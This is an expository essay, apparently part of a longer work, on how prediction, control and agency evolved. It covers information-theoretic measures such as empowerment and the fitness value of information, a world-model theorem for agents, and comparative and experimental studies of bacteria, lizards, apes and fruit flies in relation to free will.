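The cue adds 0.531 bits a generation to the growth rate. This is exactly the mutual information between the cue and the weather, which is the amount by which knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the weather. Here it reduces that uncertainty from one bit to 0.469 bits. The number of offspring doesn't affect the gain. If matched seedlings left thirty offspring instead of three, the growth rates with and without the cue would rise by the same amount, so the cue would still add 0.531 bits. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* gives the same relation for seeds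 that either germinate or stay dormant.

### When information is worth less, or more

The exact match between information and growth depends on mismatches being fatal. Suppose instead that mismatched seedlings leave one offspring each. Hedging then doubles the population every year, a rate of 1 bit. When the cue is available, the best strategy is now for all the seedlings to follow it, which gives a rate of 0.9 log₂ 3 + 0.1 log₂ 1 = 1.426 bits. The gain from the cue has fallen to 0.426 bits, and it would be zero if mismatched seedlings left as many offspring as matched ones.

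A cue can carry information and still have no value. Suppose that mismatched seedlings still leave one offspring, that 95% of years are wet, and that the cue is right 60% of the time. After a forecast of drought, the chance of a dry year is still only about 7%. Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas imply that no seedling should take the dry-year form unless that chance exceeds 25%, so the best strategy is to ignore the cue. *The Physics of Life* (2025) treats the fitness value of information as a kind of *semantic* information, which depends on what the information does for the organism as well as how much of it there is.

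The calculation also assumes that every seedling faces the same weather and receives the same forecast. Bergstrom and Lachmann contrast drought, which affects everyone at once, with predation, which mostly affects individuals separately. The distinction matters because independent errors are much less dangerous to a lineage than shared ones. If each seedling detected the cue for itself and made its own mistakes, nine in ten would respond correctly every year, even if all of them followed the cue. The population would multiply by 2.7 every year, a rate of 1.433 bits, so the cue would add 0.848 bits instead of 0.531.

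### The price of a brain

Sensors and brains use energy that an organism could have spent on reproduction. In the original example, where mismatches are fatal and everyone shares the cue, suppose this energy use multiplies everyone's offspring by a factor c, which is below 1. The growth rate then falls by log₂(1/c), so the lineage benefits from the cue if it raises the growth rate by more than that.

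| Accuracy of the cue | Gain in growth (bits) | Largest share of offspring worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.029 | 2% |
| 75% | 0.189 | 12% |
| 90% | 0.531 | 31% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

A nervous system that reduces an organism's offspring by 10% therefore gives a net benefit only if its forecasts are right at least about 73% of the time. In a steadier climate, it might give no net benefit at any accuracy. If 99 years in 100 are wet, even a perfect forecast adds only 0.081 bits, enough to offset a loss of about 5% of offspring.

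*Information theory and adaptation* (2010) lists two further factors that reduce the value of information, which are delay in getting it and the organism's limited ability to use it. For example, even a perfect forecast is useless to a seed if it arrives after the seed has germinated. *Subjective Information and Survival in a Simulated Biological System* describes models in which processing information uses some of the organism's resources. If this use is ignored, the organism does best by using as much information as it can, but if it is included, the organism has to give up some performance to save resources.

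These results make Brembs's point about trade-offs more precise. Selection favours better prediction where conditions vary, mistakes do serious harm, and useful cues are easy to obtain and arrive early. Where these conditions are not met, selection can favour a simpler organism. The models do not show how often these conditions occur in nature. They also apply to plants as well as to animals with brains, so they do not by themselves explain why some lineages evolved the ability to deliberate.

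### Empowerment

The seedlings can prepare for the weather but cannot change it. For an agent's influence on the world, Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent could send from its actuators, such as legs or motors, to its own sensors by way of the environment. In symbols,

E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the action.

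In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states it can bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate this in *Empowerment* with an agent on a grid that can sense its position and can either move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it in place. From an open cell it can reach five cells, counting its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail and it can reach only three cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

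The result depends on how many moves ahead the calculation looks. In the middle of a three-by-three room, the agent has the same one-step empowerment as in an open field. With two moves it can reach 13 cells in the field but only 9 in the room, so its two-step empowerment is lower in the room. For five moves in a ten-by-ten maze, Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells. If the agent can plan enough moves to reach every cell from every other, all positions score the same.

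Influence counts only if the agent can sense it. On a grid with a box that the agent can push, positions near the box score higher if the agent perceives the box. If the agent can't perceive it, the scores are the same as if there were no box.

Noise lowers empowerment. A light switch with two positions gives a person one bit of empowerment if the light always matches the switch, 0.531 bits if it matches 90% of the time, and none if the switch has no effect. The calculation is the same as for the desert plant's cue, with the direction of influence reversed. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) develops this symmetry. It defines "plasticity" as an agent's capacity to be influenced by what it observes, argues that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, and suggests that a system wholly lacking either is probably not an agent.

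Georgiev's measure of free will is the uncertainty that physics leaves in an agent's choice, so every agent in a deterministic world scores zero. Empowerment is nearly the opposite, because it measures how much the choice would affect what happens next. The agent in the open cell has 2.32 bits of empowerment even though the grid is deterministic.

An incompatibilist will object that the calculation assumes the agent is free. Salge and colleagues do say that it assumes a controller that is free to act. Klyubin and colleagues call the distributions over actions "free will" distributions, but they mean only that the actions come from an independent random source. Empowerment therefore describes what would follow from each action, and leaves open whether a particular agent in a deterministic world could have performed any action other than the one it did.

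One suggestion is that natural selection favors having options because they prepare an animal for whatever happens next. An animal cannot work out how each step will affect its number of descendants, but having more options usually helps. Salge and colleagues hypothesize that evolution tends to increase the empowerment of organisms, though they say that nobody has yet made a conclusive case for this.

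Salge and colleagues also describe simulations in which a program evolved the layout of sensors on an agent that moved on a grid around a central source. The layouts changed with the agent's distance from the source. Sensors evolved for positions close to the source located it in two dimensions, while those evolved for positions far away indicated only its direction. However, the program selected for empowerment directly, so the simulations show that empowerment can guide the design of useful sensors, but not that selection for survival would increase empowerment. They point out that the better test is to evolve agents for some other objective and see whether their empowerment rises anyway.

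### Rehearsing before acting

Projective simulation, the model behind Müller and Briegel's cat, describes one way an agent can pick among its options, which empowerment does not cover. Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, connects the model with the evolution of memory. In a simple animal such as the sea slug *Aplysia*, learning alters a reflex, but a stimulus still leads straight to a movement. In animals with more complex memories, recalling something doesn't have to cause any movement, which gives the animal room to rehearse.

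The agent can also vary and combine episodes, as well as recall them one after another as the cat at the desk did. For example, a cat that has jumped from the floor to the desk and seen a shelf above the desk might rehearse a jump from the desk to the shelf, which it has never made.

A made-up example shows how much rehearsal can help. A rat has two ways out of a burrow, one of which is blocked. It is equally likely to recall either exit, but its memory of the blocked one has a bad association, something like what Briegel calls an "emotion tag". A rat that acts on the first exit it recalls gets out half the time. If it can reject a bad memory once and recall an exit again, it succeeds three times in four, and with two rejections, seven times in eight. But each recall takes time, so a rat with a snake close behind it may do better not to rehearse.

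Briegel thinks that this process gives an agent a primitive kind of freedom without any new law of physics. He agrees that "random action is not the same as free action", but he thinks chance is useful in memory because it produces variations on the agent's own past, which then guide its actions. As in Mitchell's account, pseudo-random numbers would work equally well. Briegel does not claim to explain consciousness or human freedom.

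### Causal independence

Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, starts with the extent to which an organism's behaviour has internal causes. He thinks autonomous agency requires organisational closure, which means that the interactions among a system's parts produce and maintain the form of the whole. He thinks it also requires a goal that the system itself embodies. A whirlpool has closure but no goal, and he says only organisms have both so far.

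He traces five steps in the evolution of this independence:

1. A closed system keeps its internal conditions steady.
2. It perceives its surroundings and acts on them.
3. It selects among several actions.
4. It has a cognitive system.
5. It has a memory that supports a model of itself, with which it can anticipate and evaluate what its actions would lead to.

Farnsworth describes each step by the number of goal-directed control loops nested inside one another, a number he calls "will-nestedness", or N. For example, a loop that keeps an animal's blood sugar steady can sit inside a loop that controls when the animal looks for food, which can sit inside one that compares plans for finding it.

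N ranks systems by their independence, but it doesn't measure whether going from two loops to three adds as much independence as going from four to five. Biologists might also disagree about where one loop ends and another begins. Farnsworth hopes that integrated information (φ) could provide a finer measure. φ is roughly the information in a whole system beyond the information in its parts taken separately.

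For example, if two lamps wired together each repeat their own last state, cutting the wires between them changes nothing, and φ is zero. If each copies the other's last state, neither lamp's present state determines its own next state, so the connection carries information that the separate lamps lack.

φ is very cumbersome to calculate by the usual procedure, although researchers have proposed more practical estimates. Giulio Tononi and colleagues designed it for a contested theory of consciousness. Farnsworth's argument does not depend on that theory, but it assumes that φ tracks autonomy, which remains a conjecture. Even if a system had a high φ, the consequence argument would still need an answer.

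### Whether a capable agent needs a world model

An agent could conceivably do all this without representing its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often take to show that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) think the theorem shows much less. It implies that a certain kind of ideal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, but the response might be the same in every state, like that of a heater that never switches off, which contains no model of the weather.

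Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. By a world model they mean an estimate, for each state and each action, of the probability of every possible next state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action, and they never change.
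- The agent has at least two actions, and every state can lead to every other by some series of actions.
- The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps in sequence, and goals of the form "do this sequence or that one". The number n is the depth.
- The agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. So δ is zero for a perfect agent.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can watch what the agent does when given different goals can work out each probability P with an error of at most

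√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses choices that reveal what the agent knows. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent is to press it ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. When r is 2, the chance of "at most" is 38%, so a perfect agent commits to "more than". When r is 3, the chance of "at most" is 65%, so the agent switches to "at most". An observer who sees the switch at three out of ten can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time, because an agent without that information would switch at the wrong value of r and fail too often.

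Deeper goals give better estimates. For P = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the largest possible error is about 0.22 at depth 10 and about 0.065 at depth 100. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on artificial agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error shrank with depth at the rate the formula suggests, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's last assumption.

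A companion theorem shows that an agent pursuing only immediate results can act optimally without containing any of these probabilities. If one lever opens the door 30% of the time and another 20%, the agent needs to know which lever is better, but not how often either works. A world model becomes necessary when the agent has to plan several steps ahead.

The theorem proves that the agent's pattern of choices contains the information, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans, or that it knows anything in a richer sense. Whether actual AI systems contain world models is a separate, empirical question.

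*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by covering agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and agents that cannot see the true state of the world. It also shows that agents need to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement suggests.

But Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extended result applies even to an agent to which all states look the same. Such an agent can do as well as possible at the test goals by moving at random until it happens to reach the lever, and it needs its knowledge only for the first move. This works because the goals concern true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing, and because there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying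 world. Cifuentes also warns that the theorem might be false if there were a time penalty, and a lizard under a falling stone faces a severe one.

Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal would need a world model even for simple navigation problems if it had to solve them at the first attempt because failure meant death. The model could then support imagination and planning. Theories of how these abilities evolved often appeal instead to special conditions, such as scarce resources or a complicated social life.

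This idea is attractive and would make Verschure's emphasis on dealing with other agents less necessary, but the theorem establishes only what an animal would need if it had to be good at achieving a wide range of goals with several steps. It does not show that any lineage faced such a demand. An animal that eats one plant and flees from one predator might manage with a few immediate responses, and the resources a brain requires would then count against anything more.

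### The thermostat's score

The measures allow a more precise version of the *Logos* reviewer's complaint that Dennett's account gives freedom even to thermostats:

| Measure | A thermostat that switches one heater |
|---|---|
| Ashby's law | Two responses |
| Fitness value of information | Does not apply, since it leaves no offspring |
| Empowerment | Up to 1 bit at each step |
| Farnsworth's causal independence | One control loop, but no organisational closure |
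| World-model theorem | It pursues only an immediate result, so it needs no world model |

A person does not always score far higher than a heating system on empowerment, though Dennett could reply that they do. A controller with a hundred independent radiators, and a sensor for each, has up to 100 bits at every step, while a paralysed woman who can only open or close one eye has at most one. She may be planning a book, and nobody would conclude that the heating system has more free will than she does.

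The ranking goes wrong because empowerment leaves out an agent's controller, the part that chooses its actions. Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating empowerment to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" of the agent's body. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which divides empowerment by the energy needed to achieve it, likewise treats it as a property of a body in its surroundings and not of a particular controller. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly argues that, for people, the choice of actions in the formula is a way to score a situation and does not describe what anyone will do. Empowerment can therefore show that a prisoner has fewer options than someone outside, but it does not measure how wisely either of them chooses.

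The failure rate δ in the world-model theorem is closer to what the evolutionary account needs, since it compares an agent's performance with the best that any agent could achieve in the same position. By that standard, a thermostat does well at one goal and badly at almost every other, while a person can take up thousands of goals, including new ones. But δ does not account for where the goals come from. A thermostat's owner sets its temperature, and Farnsworth would exclude the thermostat for that kind of reason, however many goals it could serve.

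Defenders of the account can explain how a person differs from a thermostat while accepting that both exercise some control. To do this, they need separate measures of the range of an agent's options, how well it uses them, and whether its goals are its own. No theorem determines how to weigh these measures against each other, or how much of each an agent needs to count as having free will.

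## Comparisons across living species

Mathematical models can show when better forecasts would help an organism enough to justify having a brain, but finding out which organisms make forecasts requires studying them. Biologists compare living species, from bacteria to people, and use the differences to reconstruct the order in which prediction and control evolved.

### Prediction in single cells

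The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds ago, because it is too small to compare the concentrations at its front and back. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this kind of memory with a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1972). They quickly mixed the cells into a stronger solution of a chemical that attracts them, so that the concentration was higher than before but the same in every direction. The bacteria still swam without tumbling for a while, as they do on the way to food.

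Comparing concentrations over time works as a simple forecast, because a concentration that has been rising along one heading will probably keep rising. Suppose a bacterium can swim only left or right, at 20 micrometres a second, and takes a random direction after each tumble. If its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it, it gains 30 micrometres on each run towards the food and loses 20 on each run away. Without steering, it approaches the food at an average of 4 micrometres a second.

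Larson, Jensen and Lehman (2012), in *The Chemical Origin of Behavior is Rooted in Abiogenesis*, attribute a cell's ability to move toward nutrients mainly to 15 proteins. They see a molecular "choice" when a cell short of the amino acid serine could move toward either serine or the sugar galactose in different directions. They trace choice back to RNA molecules at the origin of life. Some of these molecules can reach their final fold by two routes, and the random motion of their atoms determines which one they take. But a stone can also bounce left or right off a ledge without making a choice. Larson and colleagues say that a molecule cannot weigh its options, so its "choice" depends on bias or probability.

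Some microbes respond to one signal in anticipation of another. *E. coli* warms up when it enters a mammal's mouth and runs short of oxygen soon afterwards in the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, found that warming alone makes the bacteria turn down genes for using oxygen, even while oxygen is plentiful. The researchers then grew bacteria in conditions where warming came before a *rise* in oxygen, and within about 100 generations the link between warming and these genes had weakened.

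Amir Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, studied how *E. coli* responds to two sugars it meets in the gut, first lactose and then maltose. Lactose switches on genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on genes for digesting lactose. Bacteria grown with lactose and no maltose for about 500 generations stopped switching on the maltose genes in response to lactose.

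This is feedforward control, like the gardener turning on the heater before the delivery arrives. Natural selection built the forecast into the lineage's genes without any individual bacterium learning which signal comes first. A cell will keep making that forecast even in an environment where it is wrong.

*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to surfaces in ponds, can change its response within its own lifetime. In the early twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Jennings reported that it tried one response after another when he irritated it repeatedly. A later attempt to replicate this failed, but used a different species. Dexter and colleagues (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to *Stentor roeseli* and squirted plastic beads at it. The cell may bend away, reverse the beating of the hairs around its mouth, or contract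 towards its anchor, and if the beads keep coming it may detach and swim off. Individual cells often skipped steps, but the order held across many trials, and the choice between contracting and detaching resembled a fair coin toss.

A cell can respond differently to the same disturbance, depending on what has already happened to it. Each disturbance could push the cell's chemistry closer to the threshold for the next response, which would not require a forecast.

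### Distance senses, memory and planning

A bacterium responds to molecules that reach it, whereas an animal with eyes can respond to things still far away. If a snake approaches at two metres a second, a lizard that sees it ten metres off has five seconds to act. The lizard can use that time because its nervous system can combine what the eyes detect with other information and quickly move the whole body.

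Lacalli (2024), in *Mental causation*, distinguishes reflexes modified by experience from deliberate choices that use memories of particular events. His example is a Yorkshire terrier named Tipper, who had to learn to tuck up her forelegs for a new harness instead of stepping into it. She needed about 80 attempts over four weeks, a pace that simple conditioning could explain. But after losing her footing twice on a newly polished floor, she refused to cross it. Lacalli thinks this almost certainly depended on an explicit memory of slipping, though he doesn't offer the story as proof. Memories of particular events allow finer adjustments in behavior, since an animal that recalls a predator in one bush can avoid that bush without avoiding all the others.

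Planning is more advanced when the goal is not part of the present situation. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) contrasts human planning with a lion's. A hungry lion flexibly combines many movements to catch its prey, but a lion that has just eaten does not plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow. Chimpanzees come closer to human planning when they prepare a stick and use it much later, in another place, to get at termites. There is also evidence that ravens and parrots plan.

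### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

An animal can do something very complicated while having little individual control over it. Tomasello's *Die Evolution des Handelns* (2024), the German edition of *The Evolution of Agency*, gives the examples of ants building anthills and spiders weaving webs. Tomasello thinks their evolved biology controls nearly all of this and the individual insect or spider decides very little. He cares less about whether a behaviour is inborn than about whether the individual controls it. If two animals have an inborn taste for sugar, but one has to eat every sweet thing it meets while the other can also consider the danger of stopping to eat, the second has more control.

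Tomasello starts from unpredictability, which affects even inborn behaviour. A squirrel is born with a tendency to hide nuts, but it still has to judge each hiding place for itself. From there he describes four kinds of agent. According to emptywheel, his example of an animal without agency is the tiny worm *C. elegans*.

Goal-directed agents first appeared among early vertebrates, for which lizards serve as a living model. They evolved under pressure from prey and predators that were fast and hard to predict. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* illustrates this kind of agency with a video of a lizard that notices a snake while eating. The lizard stops eating, flares its frill, then runs up a tree. Each step is a "go or no-go" decision, in which the animal either does something or doesn't.

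According to Tomasello, early mammals became intentional agents because they faced more competition from other goal-directed animals, including members of their own group. His main model is the squirrel. A squirrel on a branch sees a nut on a lower branch and can jump or turn back. Tomasello thinks it simulates both actions before choosing, and that a second, "executive" level of control monitors the first. If he is right, the squirrel does something like Briegel's rehearsal in memory.

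Rational agents first appeared among early apes, and the great apes are the model for them. Great apes can monitor how they make decisions. emptywheel describes a test in which one block behaves differently from the rest, and Tomasello interprets the ape as trying to find out why. He also cites chimpanzees that saw a balance beam with an opaque cup at each end and inferred that the lower cup held the banana. *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases* explains that he associates this kind of thinking with competition between group mates for valued resources.

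Early humans became socially normative agents when they had to find food together. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* contrasts children with chimpanzees that hunt monkeys in a group. After a kill, every chimpanzee grabs what it can, whether or not it took part in the hunt. Kling's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees left with their reward if they got it before their partner did, but young children stayed until their partner was rewarded too. Tomasello thinks competition between groups later extended such commitments from partners to whole cultures with shared norms.

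A group can behave in a regular pattern without following a norm in this sense. *Human and nonhuman norms* gives the example of Mormon crickets, which march in huge bands. A cricket that stops risks being eaten by the ones behind, so the band keeps moving even though each cricket pursues only its own goals. People on a crowded escalator may likewise walk because those behind keep bumping into them. To show that a norm is involved, an experimenter has to test whether individuals keep to the pattern when they could gain by breaking it, as the children did.

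### Predators, prey and hidden intentions

Tomasello regards other creatures as the most important source of uncertainty for an agent, and Verschure stresses their hidden intentions. An animal dealing with the physical world has to work out why, what, where, when and how to act. Predators, prey and later social partners add the question of *who* is acting. Verschure builds on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that brain size is related to social complexity, but thinks Dunbar did not explain what the larger brain has to control.

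*Trust and Cooperation* explains how one agent can interpret another's behavior. If you know what an agent wants, you can predict what it will do in a given situation. If you also see what it does, you can infer what it believes. For example, a dog that wants its ball and runs to the wrong bush presumably believes the ball is there.

Verschure argues that humans and other social animals have an inborn tendency to see events as the result of intentions. He cites experiments in which nine-month-old babies distinguished an adult who refused to give them something from one who tried but dropped it. The babies got nothing either way, so they must have been responding to more than the outcome. Ten-month-olds can infer how much someone values a goal from the effort she makes to reach it.

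These experiments support an early ability in humans, but they don't show when it evolved. Verschure also counts animals' instinct to freeze when they detect a predator as an early sign of this tendency. That seems less convincing, because an animal can freeze at a certain kind of movement or shadow without inferring any intention. Likewise, the tentacled snake, which exploits a fish's escape reflex, needs only to predict where the fish will go. Even in apes, the tendency may be narrower than in people. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (2026) found the limit its title describes.

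Comparisons between species could test the social hypothesis against Tomasello's broader one. *Trust and Cooperation* describes tests in which chimpanzees and orangutans did about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on tasks about space, objects and causes, but very differently on social tasks. Orangutans spend much of their lives alone, so a busy social life does not seem necessary to maintain skill with objects. It might still have been necessary for that skill to evolve, because orangutans could have inherited it from more social ancestors.

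### Whether all life has agency

Rosslenbroich and colleagues think Tomasello's scale starts much too late, because there is "no life without agency". They define agency as the activity by which an organism maintains itself and deals with its environment, and they divide it into five levels:

1. The organism keeps its basic processes going.
2. It grows and develops.
3. It acts on its surroundings in a directed way, as bacteria do when they follow a chemical, or animals when they use reflexes.
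4. It chooses flexibly between ways to reach a goal.
5. It pursues a goal that it has conceived in advance.

Their example of the first level is a cell maintaining its outer membrane. If the membrane starts to harden, the cell adds more unsaturated fats, and if it becomes too fluid, the cell adds more saturated ones. This is control in the sense defined earlier. It takes continuous work, as does everything else a cell does. Each hour, the cells of a resting person use and rebuild about 1.7 kilograms of ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy.

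Some writers who share much of this outlook define agency more narrowly. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues reserve the term for the processes by which an organism manages its interactions with its surroundings, which excludes its internal maintenance. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues deny that kittens are acting as agents when their mother pulls them close to warm them. Rosslenbroich and colleagues reply that kittens old enough to leave could do so, and that they stay because they like the warmth. They also count a cat falling off a roof as acting, because it turns to land on its feet.

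The turn is a good example of control, but the fall is not. If everything that happens to a living thing counts as its agency, the word no longer distinguishes what an animal does from what happens to it, and asking whether an animal was free requires that distinction.

Part of this dispute is about words, since nobody denies that bacteria follow gradients or that squirrels are more flexible. But it also affects what natural selection can explain. Selection works on things that already survive and reproduce. If agency comes with life itself, selection could extend it but could not have produced it. On Tomasello's narrower definition, organisms existed long before agents did, and selection could have produced agency in organisms that lacked it.

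### From living species to ancestors

Biologists infer the order in which abilities evolved by finding which species share an ability and placing those species on a family tree. If all the great apes can plan, for example, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor could too. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* uses this reasoning, arguing that the same capacity is unlikely to have evolved separately several times in a short period. Tomasello therefore uses the thinking of living great apes as a guide to how our ancestors thought five or six million years ago.

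In *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, Moll questions the use of modern chimpanzees as a model for the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have been evolving since the split for as long as we have, and some of their abilities may be new. The problem is worse when lizards are used as a model for the ancestors of squirrels, because squirrels did not descend from lizards, and the lines leading to lizards and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago.

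```
              .--- lizards
       .------|
       |      '--- birds
  -----|
       |      .--- squirrels
       '------|
              '--- apes
```

Ravens and parrots belong on the upper branch with the lizards. If they plan as apes do, either planning evolved separately in birds and mammals, or a very old common ancestor could plan and the lizards lost the ability. Separate evolution seems more likely, and it would mean that Tomasello's four steps describe only the route that led to humans. It would also strengthen the case that selection favours planning, since planning would have evolved twice rather than once. But similar behaviour does not guarantee a similar mechanism, a point that *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?* makes about comparisons between apes and children.

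The choice of model species can also make the steps look sharper than they are. *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* cites evidence that snakes seek out company and associate with particular individuals. Snakes may need only goal-directed agency to do this, but that needs testing, and a scale that places all reptiles below all mammals discourages researchers from testing it.

Fossils sometimes help with dates. MacIver and colleagues (2017), in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates*, measured fossil eye sockets and found that eyes had nearly tripled in size before vertebrates lived permanently on land. Bigger eyes add little visual range in water, so these animals were probably already looking through air. But fossils can't show whether an animal considered two routes before it moved. Even warm-bloodedness, which lets animals stay active in the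 cold, is hard to date. Rosslenbroich and colleagues report one proposal that it evolved before the mammal and bird lines separated, although many of its skeletal signs appeared later and piecemeal in the mammal line.

Another difficulty is that an ability may be useful now for reasons unrelated to its origin. Feathers help birds fly, but early feathers may have kept dinosaurs warm. A squirrel's ability to simulate a jump helps it reach nuts, but selection may first have favoured this ability for escaping predators.

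The experiments on bacteria partly avoid this problem because researchers could observe selection as it happened, which they cannot do with the ancestors of apes. When warming no longer predicted a loss of oxygen, the bacteria's anticipatory response weakened, which is good evidence that the earlier link between warming and oxygen loss had maintained it.

### Where free will begins

Tomasello and Rosslenbroich and colleagues build their scales out of agency. Other writers use the words "free will" but start using them at very different points:

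| Author | Who has free will | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brembs | Animals as simple as flies, snails and worms | Their brains vary behaviour and control how much it varies |
| Larson and colleagues | Perhaps multicellular organisms that can foresee threats | They can make decisions of their own |
| Lacalli | Species whose members differ through learning and memory | Their behaviour varies more than biology alone explains |
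| Verschure | Agents that meet all six of his conditions | They can deal with other agents' intentions and norms |
| Dennett | People with moral competence | They can be held responsible |

The table omits Müller and Briegel's cats and crows because they have only "free agency". Most of these differences come from definitions, so further studies of worms or cats would not remove them. Larson and colleagues also suggest that natural selection may have enabled organisms to "transcend strict determinism". They present their proposal as an extension of Dennett's, but Dennett's main point was that nothing needs to transcend determinism to have real options.

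Unlike the others, Lacalli treats free will as a property of a species and agency as a property of individuals. He accepts that circumstances and past events predetermine what each individual does. He therefore asks whether the range of behaviour across a species is wider than genetic and bodily differences can explain.

Suppose biologists measure how close a person can get to a crow before it flies off. If the distance varies a great deal among crows, and much of the variation comes from what each crow has experienced and remembered, then crows have free will under this proposal. Moths do not if their distances vary only because of differences in their genes and bodies. Lacalli thinks a suitable statistical test could show whether a species has free will and even rank species by how much they have.

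The proposal would make a philosophical question measurable, but it is doubtful that it would measure free will. If every crow grew up in an identical cage, their range of behaviour would shrink, although each crow could still learn as much as before. Animals with only conditioned reflexes could also score highly, because different lives would condition them differently. Yet Lacalli denies that such reflexes give individuals agency.

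Lacalli grants free will to each individual because the individual belongs to a species that has it. But a sleepwalker and a man who has planned a murder belong to the same species, and a judge needs to know what distinguishes them. Lacalli could say that only the murderer exercised individual agency. Agency would then fill the role people usually give to free will, and the consequence argument would apply to it just as it does to free will.

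## Experiments on flies, rats and people, and simulated predators

Comparing crows can show that behaviour varies within a species, but not what makes a particular crow fly off at a particular moment. To find that out, researchers have to keep an animal's surroundings constant, record from its brain, or change one thing and see whether the animal acts differently.

### Flies in a white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Brembs and colleagues (2007) asked why a fly turns when nothing around it changes. They glued each fruit fly to a copper hook inside a small, evenly lit white drum. The fly beat its wings but stayed in place, and a meter on the hook measured how hard it was trying to turn. Thirteen flies flew like this for half an hour each. Two other groups of thirteen could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe on the wall, and the other saw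 an even pattern.

Fruit flies change direction in short, sharp turns, and the flies in the blank drum kept making them as if they had something to react to. The obvious explanation is noise. On this view, a fly's brain simply converts stimuli into movements, and random disturbances in its neurons sometimes set off a turn. The researchers compared the gaps between turns with several series that a computer generated at random:

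- In the simplest series, a turn was equally likely at every moment, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies had too many long gaps to match it.
- In another, the rate of turning itself drifted at random. This gave enough long gaps, but their order made no difference. The order of the flies' gaps did matter, because shuffling them destroyed some of the structure in the recordings.
- In the most elaborate series, a chain of random processes drove one another. This produced some correlation between distant gaps, but less than in the flies.

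The researchers then used part of each recording to forecast the rest. Their forecasts improved when they used nonlinear models, in which a small difference now can have a disproportionate effect later. They concluded that noise cannot be the only source of the turns and that the fly's brain has a mechanism for starting them.

A simple rule shows how such a mechanism could be unpredictable without involving chance. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, and multiplies the result by four. An imaginary fly applies the rule repeatedly, turning right whenever the new number is above one half and left when it is below. Starting from 0.300, the fly turns right three times, left three times, right once, and then left. Starting from 0.301, it makes the same first seven turns, but the eighth is to the right. Someone who had measured the starting number to two decimal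 places could not have predicted the eighth turn. Maye and colleagues stress that the process behind the real flies' behaviour may also be deterministic.

The study is stronger evidence against simple noise than for any particular mechanism. The researchers tried to imitate the flies with a simulated agent made of three connected nonlinear generators. They could adjust it to turn like a fly or to show the same nonlinear pattern as a fly, but not both at once. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* reanalyses the recordings with different measures and also finds little randomness, but it is not a replication, because the data come from the same flies.

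*Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion* provides independent support from fish. Zebrafish larvae in uniform surroundings swam in bursts about 1.2 seconds apart and tended to make several turns in one direction before switching to the other. If the direction of each turn had been random, like the toss of a fair coin, only one run in sixteen would have reached five turns. Long runs were significantly more common than random turning would produce.

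### Whether variable behaviour is an evolved trait

Brembs argues from this and related work that variability is a useful trait that evolved and that brains regulate. There is good evidence that brains regulate it. A tethered fly at first turns left and right equally often, but if an infrared beam heats it whenever it tries to turn left, it learns to stop turning left. It narrows its behaviour more slowly when it can learn from something in its surroundings instead. In walking flies, silencing certain neurons deep in the brain removed a characteristic pattern from the timing of the flies' activity. The feeding movements of the sea slug *Aplysia* also vary by default, and training makes them regular.

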